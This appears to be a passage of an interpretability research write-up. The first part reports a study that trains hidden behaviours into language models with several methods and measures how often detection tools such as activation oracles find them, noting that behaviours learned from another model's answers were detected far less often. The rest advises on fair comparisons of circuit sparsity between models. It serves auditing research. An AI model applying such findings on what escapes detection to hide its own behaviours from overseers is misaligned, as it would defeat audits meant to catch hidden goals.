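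They instilled each behaviour with seven training methods and measured how often it appeared on suitable prompts. They adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate, which brought this rate to within 6 percentage points of a reference version for most versions of a behaviour. They then tried to detect the behaviour with four tools, including activation oracles.

Large differences remained after this matching, so the strength of the behaviour did not fully explain them. But the ranking of training methods often changed between behaviours and between the two base models, so testing only Italian food on one base model could easily lead to a wrong general conclusion.

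The training text mattered too. When the researchers generated new text for the submarine behaviour but kept the training method and strength the same, the behaviour was usually harder to detect. An apparent difference between two training methods may therefore come from their datasets.

Activation oracles identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time in models that learned it from another model's answers, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly, although both kinds of model showed the behaviour about equally often.

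The study doesn't show how much strength matters by itself, because the researchers never trained the same behaviour at several strengths. They repeated the training with three different orders of the data and found little variation. But they did this only for the cake behaviour, which was hard to detect in most versions, so the results had little room to vary.

### What to match

**Pretraining loss.** Gao and colleagues found that training on more text lowered the loss but usually made the circuits larger. An undertrained model can therefore look more interpretable. Models being compared should have the same loss, or the comparison should include several models of each kind and plot the score against the loss.

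Two models with the same pretraining loss can still differ in skill on a particular task. It helps to test both full models on the same prompts and compare them only on prompts that both get right by a similar margin. Each circuit should then recover the same share of its own model's behaviour.

Models should be compared using the same unit of analysis, such as heads with heads or single weights with single weights. If the score counts edges, the search should be able to remove edges in both models. Reporting both nodes and edges makes it easy to see whether the result depends on the unit.

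A fair comparison needs dictionaries with the same number of active features per token, because extra active features alone can raise the replacement score.

**Search effort.** Gao and colleagues gave every model the same number of search runs, but that number may be enough for one model and too small for another. Their early runs usually gave poor results, and later ones were much better. A plot of the smallest circuit found so far against the number of runs would show whether the dense model's circuits were still shrinking when the search stopped.

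Both models need the same kind of ablation, and ideally the result should hold under more than one kind. Swapping activations between paired prompts can miss part of a mechanism. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the model has to track whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping misses the nodes that copy the name. Mean ablation finds these nodes, but the search may exploit it in other ways.

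The random network and the nonsense task then provide a baseline for each model. Training several models with each method is also better than scoring more features from one model. A thousand features from a single model give a precise average for that model, but they don't show whether another training run would give the same result.
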